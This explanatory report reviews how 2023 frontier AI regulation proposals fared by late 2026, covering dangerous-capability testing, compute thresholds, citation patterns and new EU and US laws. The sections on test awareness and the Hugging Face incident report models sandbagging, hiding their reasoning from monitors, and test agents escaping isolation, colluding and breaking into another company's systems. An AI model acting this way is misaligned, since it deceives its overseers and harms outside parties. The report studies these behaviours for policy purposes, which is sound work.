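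In this case the written tests seem to have overestimated the danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The trial does not show that those developers were wrong to be careful, because a trained biologist might get much more help from the same model than an undergraduate. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

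The trial is also too old to provide much evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and the results came out six months after that. A regulator that wanted a trial like this before every release would either have to delay each model for most of a year or rely on results from the previous generation. The method is more useful for measuring how much written tests overestimate dangerous capabilities, though researchers would have to repeat it as models improve and people get better at using them.

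Hacking tests are closer to real attacks because testers can build a network for a model to attack. AISI has experts build "cyber ranges", simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses that a model has to attack from start to finish by itself. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had already seen a jump in ability when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

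This is a success for the kind of testing Shevlane and colleagues proposed. The institute also uses 95 narrower hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, much like the graded tests they wanted, so it can see models improving before they can complete a full attack. The ranges lack some of the security a real network may have, so a model that completes one might still fail against a well-defended company, but it has done much more than answer questions about hacking.

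### OpenAI calls a model "Critical"

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level. The announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find unknown security flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
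- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

This is much more specific than anything in the 2023 papers, which left open where to draw the line. It is still not a pass-or-fail score, since two experts could disagree about how many systems count as "many" or how new an attack has to be.

The test scores did not settle the question either. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. But a perfect score shows only that the test has become too easy, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and during the test Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating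 system, and it broke into both using previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI took a few weeks to reach this conclusion. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, said only that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. Over the following weeks, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. This is roughly how Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to respond to a worrying result.

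OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the announcement. It treated Astra much more like a model in the second-to-last row of Anderljung and colleagues' table, which can be sold with strong guardrails, even though "Critical" sounds like the bottom row, where a developer may not release the model. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to people who defend computer systems.

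Under the 2023 scheme, this would be the right row if the guardrails worked. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's collection of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. That is a big improvement, but about one attempt in 12 still got past the refusals. OpenAI has other filters and monitors to catch some of the rest. They also catch some innocent users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned they might slow or stop work unrelated to hacking.

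Astra shows that a company can set a threshold in advance, admit that a model has crossed it, and accept some delay. It is weaker evidence that the threshold was in the right place or that the safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran or arranged the tests, and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, all while it had an expensive product to release.

### Models that recognise a test

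Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model able to recognise a test might behave well only during tests. In 2023 this worry was mostly theoretical. Researchers have since found considerable evidence that leading models can often tell tests from ordinary use, as Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes in *Evaluation Awareness*.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI in 2025 and found that models sometimes took into account that they were being tested when deciding how to respond. In one case, a model deliberately did badly on a test after finding information that suggested a high score would count against it.

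AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for the previous model. But its output showed that it had recognised a test in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Testers who rely on explicit statements in the output will therefore miss most cases.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but the possibility that it will makes the tests of Astra hard to interpret. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built honeypots, the staged temptations that Shevlane and colleagues had recommended. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, which may well be true. OpenAI had also trained Astra to respect security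 restrictions more reliably.

METR had explained in June why a result like this might not be reassuring. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to underperform in a test without getting caught, it succeeded. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it hides its abilities without being told to, but OpenAI's monitors might not notice if it did.

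One way to avoid the problem is to test a model on ordinary work. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. This is better evidence about everyday use than a honeypot, although a model that writes less about its intentions might also get fewer flags. The simulation also provides little evidence about rare situations that those tasks did not include.

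Tests can fail to predict how a model behaves in use, even when it isn't hiding anything. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but did about as well on standard tests. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real conversations, models with good test results sometimes gave unsafe or ambiguous medical answers. This assumption has therefore mostly held up badly. Tests still give useful information about how a model behaves, but nobody can yet provide the strong assurance that Shevlane and colleagues wanted before the release of a highly dangerous model.

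### What 10^26 operations can buy now

Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in July 2023 and warned that it would become less useful as training became more efficient.

The table shows how much computation would produce a model of the same ability in later years if efficiency improved threefold or sixfold a year. It also shows the cost, starting from the paper's rough figure of $100 million and keeping the price of computation at its 2023 level:

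| Date | Threefold a year | Cost | Sixfold a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million |
| July 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| July 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $11 million | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |
| July 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.7 million | 4.6 × 10^23 | $460,000 |

At either rate, a model exactly at the threshold in 2023 would be far below it three years later. Trager and colleagues' much lower example threshold of 10^24 FLOP would still cover the model at the threefold rate but not at the sixfold rate. A threshold lowered to match the sixfold rate would also cover companies that spend only $460,000 on training and may not be able to pay for months of evaluation.

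The threshold still has some value. According to Bengio and colleagues, the cost of training the leading models has grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so a fixed figure probably still catches the companies at the frontier. That may be enough for a regulator that mainly wants to know who is building the newest models. The threshold is much less useful for tracking an ability that was new three years ago and is still dangerous.

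Dangerous capabilities seem to be spreading faster than the 2023 papers assumed. Anderljung and colleagues expected other developers to need one or two years to catch up. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind. AISI warns that the V4-Pro result does not show whether open models will match more recent jumps in hacking ability as quickly.

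Developers have also found ways to improve a model without a larger training run. Much recent progress has come from further training after the initial run and from *inference-time scaling*, which lets a model do more computation while it works on an answer. A threshold for training computation could count the further training, but it leaves out the computation done when people use the model. One customer could use 100 times more computation per problem than another and might get much better results from the same model, but the regulator would see the same figure for both. Bengio and colleagues say that inference-time scaling may therefore weaken rules based on training computation.

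The other hope was that smaller or earlier models would give a warning about later ones. This works fairly well for some general trends, but less well for behaviour. METR relied on one of these trends when its measurement of Sol failed. AISI, however, found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter a lot. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model will cheat about as often as the last one, even if it is only slightly more capable.

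### An attack before any release

During internal tests of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have because OpenAI wanted to find out what the models could do.

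OpenAI had meant to keep the agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) apart from each other and off the internet, but the agents got round both restrictions. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board, divided up the work, and looked for answers on other companies' computers.

The test was part of the cause. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it, so they kept going, but none of this improved their scores.

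OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent first sent a message to others on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month. But the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant it was. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

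Shevlane and colleagues foresaw much of this, including models that break out of their computer environment, collude with other AI systems or attack their own developer. The testing during training that they recommended might have helped here. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training went on. It used a monitor it had improved after the incident, so the warning would have been harder to see at the time.

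But a deployment gate could not have prevented the attack, because there was no deployment to stop. This is a good argument for the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues described, and for security rules during testing. An inspector who checked the company's isolation and monitoring before the tests might have been more useful than one who read the results afterwards.

The incident also showed that an evaluation that gives each task to a separate agent will underestimate what many agents can do if they find a way to cooperate. Training computation would have given little warning either, because OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol, and the agents responsible for most of the activity were using a very large amount of computation to reason about their tasks.

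Outsiders could examine only part of what happened. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warning signs in May and the days when OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

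AISI, a government evaluator, had a similar problem the same month. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, as testers often need to do to see everything a model can do. In 2023, such testing seemed to be a matter of getting good enough access to the model, but it now also requires a laboratory that the model cannot get out of.

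### Are the tests ready?

Many more tests exist than in 2023, and more people know how to run them. AISI has tested leading models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. At that rate, a test that could measure models up to eight times better than today's would last only two years. Evaluators therefore have to keep replacing their tests, as OpenAI did when Astra got everything right on ExploitBench.

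Governments have also started to agree on methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes a list, published by a network of national institutes, of recommended practices for automated tests and questions the network has not settled. The network continued this work at a meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Agreement on methods should make it easier to compare results from different countries, but it does not settle which result should stop a release.

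Companies have made progress too. In 2025, 12 of them published or updated documents explaining how they would manage the risks of more capable models, Bengio and colleagues report. Most of these commitments were voluntary, and there was little evidence of how well they worked. Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing before release had become harder in the year since their previous report, because models had become better at recognising tests and finding loopholes in them. Many tests also fail to measure what they are meant to. For example, a model can sometimes find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut.

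Some of these problems were clear well before the latest models. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed evaluators and developers and warned that companies could manipulate tests, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. The institute advised governments not to base policy on tests alone, but still wanted regulators to be able to block a release that looked unsafe.

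Time may be the hardest thing to provide. AISI has to read transcripts to rule out cheating, and it worries that faster releases will put pressure on outside evaluators to skip this work. O'Brien says these evaluators already lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing. More time alone would not be enough. METR says that to find out whether a model has stopped misbehaving or just become better at hiding it, evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not give them.

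## How widely were the papers cited, and for what?

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, had 162 citations by April 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. That is an average of about five a month.

The site classes nine of the 162 citations of *Frontier AI Regulation* as "influential". Both figures probably come from Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research that presents its counts this way. Its software estimates how heavily a citing paper relies on the work it cites. If the estimates are roughly right, most of the citing papers mention *Frontier AI Regulation* briefly or as background, which is normal for academic citations.

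No dated count from the same index is available for *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, or for other 2023 papers such as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* and *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The figure of 162 therefore isn't enough to tell which of the two central papers researchers cite more, or whether they cite either more than other work on AI governance from that year.

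### Why another index would give a different number

Google Scholar searches much of the web and picks up theses and think-tank reports. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, depend more on academic records. Older commercial indexes often miss work that exists only as a preprint, a paper posted online without waiting for peer review.

The rules for counting differ too. Rankless' *Jonas Schuett*, an undated profile based on OpenAlex, counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited. It lists 165 citations across 12 papers for Schuett, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others. If that total included the 162 citations that Longterm Wiki gives for one of his papers, his other 11 would have three between them, which is hard to believe. Rankless more likely counted far fewer citations for that paper or left it out.

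Citations of preprints are especially easy to miscount because several copies of a preprint can exist. Anderljung and colleagues posted four versions on the preprint server arXiv between July and November 2023, and OpenAI published a copy on its own website. AI:FAR's *Academic papers*, a list kept by a research programme at Cambridge, includes a third location, the commercial database ProQuest. An index that doesn't recognise these as the same paper will split the paper's citations between them. An index that covers only reference lists may also miss citations by lawyers, who tend to cite in footnotes.

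### What other authors used the papers for

Citation counts don't show why people cited a paper, so this sample covers six documents on AI regulation that each cite at least one of the 2023 proposals. Two of them, the article by Toner and Fist on design choices for regulation and the critique of licensing by Guha and colleagues, came up earlier. The third is an article that Anderljung and his co-author Anton Korinek wrote for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The others are *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues; *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by Belfield; and *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

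| Citing document | What it cites | Main use | Link to the authors of the central papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Fist, October 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Definition of frontier AI | Fist co-wrote the cited paper |
| Anderljung and Korinek, January 2024 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Definition, in an article about their own proposal | Both co-wrote the cited paper |
| Guha and colleagues, 2024 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Licensing, with criticism | One had given feedback on the cited paper |
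| Schuett and colleagues, 2024 | Both central papers | Definitions; the case for regulation and its building blocks | Three of five co-wrote at least one |
| Belfield, September 2024 | Both central papers | Compute threshold | Has written other papers with several of them |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025 | *Coordinated Pausing* | Example of an earlier proposal | None apparent |

Citations in this small group are most often for the definition. Three months after *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, Toner and Fist called it "the main existing paper proposing frontier AI regulation". Writers on the subject in late 2023 would have had few other papers to cite, so some of its citations are probably due to its early publication.

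Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, cites both central papers for the idea that models trained with more computation should get more scrutiny. This describes *Frontier AI Regulation* fairly, but it fits *Model evaluation for extreme risks* only loosely, because that paper tied decisions to test results and set no compute threshold. Belfield also says the threshold is meant to rise over time so that it continues to cover only a few systems, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had discussed lowering it.

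A citation count can also miss similar ideas that appear without a citation. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve a frontier training run before it starts, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. This is very close to the development licence in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but he doesn't cite the paper at that point. He may have taken the idea from the paper or from the older industries he mentions.

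Schuett and colleagues make the fullest use of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which they call the most relevant source in recent scholarship on the subject. They rely on its account of the regulatory challenges and on its building blocks for regulation, then consider how detailed the rules should be, a question it left fairly open.

A law could state the principle that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, or it could set a detailed rule, such as requiring a dangerous-capability evaluation that follows a particular protocol. A detailed rule is easier to enforce, but it can become outdated and encourage companies to follow its wording rather than its purpose. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and close oversight, then making the requirements more specific as regulators learn more. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are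 still new and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They say readers who reject these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start. On licensing, they refer readers to Guha and colleagues and two other works.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* cites *Coordinated Pausing* in a footnote listing several proposals for international agreements. The placement is slightly odd, since Alaga and Schuett's scheme was mainly about what developers should do when one company's model fails a test. A citation like this shows that somebody knew of the paper, but not that they used its argument.

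None of the six citing documents cites *Model evaluation for extreme risks* mainly for its list of dangerous capabilities. This is probably mainly because the sample consists of writing on policy and law, and people who design tests have more reason to use the list. Even if the sample had been random, finding no such use would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a share above about 39 per cent of all citing documents (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). Because the sample isn't random, it shows that the uses found in it exist but not how common they are.

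### Citations in official documents

Academic indexes usually leave out parliamentary testimony and many government reports, so citations in them have to be counted separately. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists three such citations of *Frontier AI Regulation* in its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). Yoshua Bengio cited the paper in written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, within about three weeks of its publication. Samuel Hammond cited it in testimony to the House of Representatives later that year. The interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety, published in 2024, also cited it.

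Two of the three citations involve Bengio, who had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and also led the work on the international report, so the citations are not fully independent. Senate testimony gives the views of a witness, and accepting it does not mean the Senate has adopted the proposal. The citation in the international report is probably the most significant because governments had asked for that report, but it reviewed evidence and did not commit any government to requiring licences.

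GovAI also reports that negotiators on the EU AI Act referred to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, and that the paper formed the basis of a forthcoming OECD report. GovAI employed several of the paper's authors and relied on donors, so it had reasons to present its influence favourably. Its claims about particular documents are still useful because other people can check them.

### How much came from the authors' own circle?

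Three of the six documents in the sample have at least one author who co-wrote a central paper. A wider definition would include Belfield and bring the count to four. He has also written with Anderljung and with others who co-wrote the central papers, including Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe, according to the *Markus Anderljung* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography.

The best estimate from this sample is therefore half, or two-thirds under the wider definition, but it is very uncertain. Three hits in a random sample of six would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. A reliable figure would require comparing the author lists of all 162 citing papers with those of the two central papers, which together have 38 different authors.

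If a high share of the citations were self-citations, the count would partly measure how productive one group was. *Frontier AI Regulation* would probably have been cited many times even if nobody outside the group had found it useful. A high share would not be surprising or improper, because the field was small in 2023, many of the people in it had worked on the central papers, and researchers cite their earlier work when they continue it.

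According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its researchers also studied the limits of frontier AI regulation, including how it may become insufficient as capable models spread. In one paper, Anderljung and co-authors suggested helping society avoid, defend against and recover from harmful uses of AI. Some citations from the authors' colleagues may therefore be fairly critical.

### A term with several meanings

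Anderljung and Korinek wrote in Lawfare that their July 2023 paper had introduced the term "frontier" AI models. This is too generous to the July paper, because Shevlane and colleagues had already used and defined the term in May. What the July paper introduced was a particular meaning, in which a model's possible danger makes it a frontier model. That meaning didn't last long, even among the people who proposed it:

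| When | Source | What makes a model "frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | It is close to or beyond the most capable models and differs from others in scale, design or mix of abilities |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | It is highly capable and could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety |
| January 2024 | Anderljung and Korinek | It is at the frontier of capability and could be dangerous |
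| 2024 | Schuett and colleagues | It can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced systems |
| September 2024 | Belfield | It took more training computation than any earlier model and may threaten national security |

Anderljung co-wrote the first four. An old but dangerous model would count as a frontier model under the July 2023 definition, but not under the one he and Schuett used a year later. For definitions based on the cutting edge, Toner and Fist suggested distinguishing a "thin" frontier, with only models of unprecedented ability or scale, from a "thicker" one that also includes some models slightly behind.

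The British government helped to spread the term "frontier AI". In 2023 it set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute, and held an international summit on the safety of frontier AI at Bletchley Park. For the summit it published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, after getting comments from a panel of eight experts. Three of them (Bengio, Paul Christiano and Sara Hooker) had co-written one of the central papers. Another, Arvind Narayanan, had argued against licensing.

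By 2025 people were using the term "frontier AI" to argue against the original approach. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use it to identify a part of the industry, but propose that laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. The spread of the term is therefore poor evidence that the 2023 proposals had won support.

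Some critics wanted to drop the term. In *The Harms of Terminology* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024), Gina Helfrich argues that people should reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Helfrich associates the term with people who promote AI as a threat to human existence, and objects to the colonial history behind the image of a frontier.

The word "frontier" makes building the newest models sound like exploration, which flatters the companies involved. It also draws attention to what the next model might do, and someone wrongly refused a loan by an older system may not care whether that system is at the frontier. But a regulator that wants to deal with unusually capable models needs some name for them. "The most capable general-purpose models" would avoid the imagery, though people would still disagree about which models it covers.

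### Could the papers have influenced policy without being cited?

Some authors had more direct ways to influence governments. According to his profile on GovAI's website, Markus Anderljung was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office and was later a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI wrote memos for British officials and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. If an official learned about deployment gates from a colleague on secondment, the resulting policy might not cite anything.

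Official documents can also influence researchers. Schuett and colleagues took their 2024 definition of "frontier AI" from an international set of company commitments, whose wording varied slightly from a definition the British government had published for its 2023 summit. Some of these researchers had helped to make the term popular a year earlier.

GovAI says the US government was "now" exploring customer checks for cloud companies, the subject of Egan and Heim's October 2023 paper. The government document it links to is an order from January 2021. The paper may have improved the idea or applied it to AI more carefully, but it cannot have caused the order.

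A matching number is stronger evidence that a paper influenced a policy than a shared idea is, especially if the number is somewhat arbitrary, as 10^26 FLOP was. Even then, the researchers and the officials could both have got it from someone else. To show that a paper caused a policy, we would need drafts or officials' accounts of how a provision changed after somebody read the paper.

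## Which of the proposals became law?

By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had turned parts of the 2023 proposals into law. These laws mostly made developers of frontier models report to governments and publish safety plans, and the EU also made them test their models. But neither the EU nor any American legislature required a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. For a few weeks in 2026 the Trump administration did demand a licence from one company, using a law meant for exports.

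### The senators' licence and Biden's reporting duty

The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 proposed a licence similar to the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The framework listed GPT-4 as an example of a model it would cover, although *Frontier AI Regulation* had said that licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome. The framework was only an outline, so Congress had no bill to vote on.

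President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a compute threshold for reporting but did not require a licence. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training runs, their protection of the weights and the results of red-team tests, but they could still release a model after reporting an alarming result. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which could cover some of the smaller specialised models.

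In August 2024, *Certified Safe* described these reporting rules as the only current measures in the United States and noted that no existing model was large enough to be covered by them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the general threshold probably affected very few models.

Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the 10^26 figure less than four months before the order. The order does not cite their paper or give a source for the number.

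### The European Union can restrict a model after its release

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, has stronger requirements. According to Schuett and colleagues, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

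A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before its training ends, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, carry out its own evaluation of a model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

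The Commission's powers under the AI Act are much closer to those of the supervisory authority in *Frontier AI Regulation* than to a licensing scheme. A slow regulator delays a release under a licensing scheme, but under the Act the model stays on the market while the regulator decides. The Commission's power to recall a model is also nearly useless once people have downloaded the weights.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, adds something like a deployment gate. Companies that sign it set their own limits on acceptable risk in advance and agree not to release a model that exceeds them. They also agree to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, but each company makes the first judgment about whether its model is within its limits.

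### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. The bill also included a deployment gate, which would have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. Developers would have judged that risk themselves instead of applying for a licence, and the state's attorney general could have sued any that broke the rule.

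Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, even though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in high-risk settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models, so his first objection is unlikely to have been decisive. The new law kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

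California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to a summary by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for models. Newsom's office said the law built on a report the state had commissioned, and did not credit the 2023 papers.

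New York's RAISE Act lost its deployment gate in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

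Illinois went further on audits with SB 315, which requires an independent audit every year from 2028. Tam describes these as compliance audits, which suggests that auditors will mainly check whether a company meets its obligations. An auditor could find that a company had fully followed its safety plan and still not know whether the plan was good enough. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

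| Element | In the 2023 proposals | In EU and US law by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP as an example, with doubts about how long it would be useful | 10^25 in the EU; 10^26 in California and New York |
| Reporting | Training plans, risk assessments and incidents | In force in the EU and California; from January 2027 in New York |
| Required evaluations | Before, during and after training | In force in the EU; California makes developers publish how they assess risks |
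| External audit | Before release, and preferably during training | Illinois, yearly from 2028; part of the EU's voluntary code |
| Power to block or restrict a model | Held by a regulator | The EU can restrict or recall a model |
| Licence | Before release, and perhaps before training | None |

Legislatures therefore adopted requirements for reporting and safety plans much more readily than requirements for prior permission. Audits fit this pattern less well, because no state law had an audit requirement in force in December 2026. The American laws also fall well short of requiring a licence. Even a rule that let developers decide for themselves, and punished only bad decisions, did not survive in California or New York.

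### A licence that lasted a few weeks

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

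Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence anyway. It told Anthropic by letter that the company needed one before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or letting any foreign person use them, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The requirement also covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic. The company switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

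The department withdrew the requirement around the end of the month. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who should not have it.

This was legally a licence, and it interrupted the use of two leading models, but it was very different from the kind proposed in 2023. The letter went to one company about models its customers were already using, and mainly concerned who could use them. Under a licensing system, every developer would know beforehand what evidence of safety it had to provide. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" because it lacked a better power.

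The government kept some informal control after that. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. Its sources were two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government approved releases. If the report is right, a developer may in practice have to wait for permission that no law requires, with no published standard to meet and no obvious decision to appeal.

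The administration finished its voluntary review framework in August but kept it classified. The framework exempts open-source models, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report. That exemption is nearly the opposite of what Anderljung and colleagues wanted, since they were especially worried about open-weight releases.

On 29 September leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks, but seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and by early December it had told developers to hire external safety auditors before the end of the year. American companies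 may have outside auditors well before Illinois requires them, but a company that refuses faces no clear penalty.

### What Congress had in front of it

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any bill requiring evaluation before release. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced one in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a model unless they complied, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Changing the definition of a covered model would require Congress's approval, so the threshold could easily become outdated.

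Newer bills were stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced with a Republican colleague in July 2026.

| Bill | Who would test or check | What the government could do | Stage in early December 2026 |
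|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Fine a developer that released a model without complying | Introduced in 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing programme | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model | Revised by its Democratic sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a release | Discussion draft |
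| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse approval before release | Announced in the Senate |

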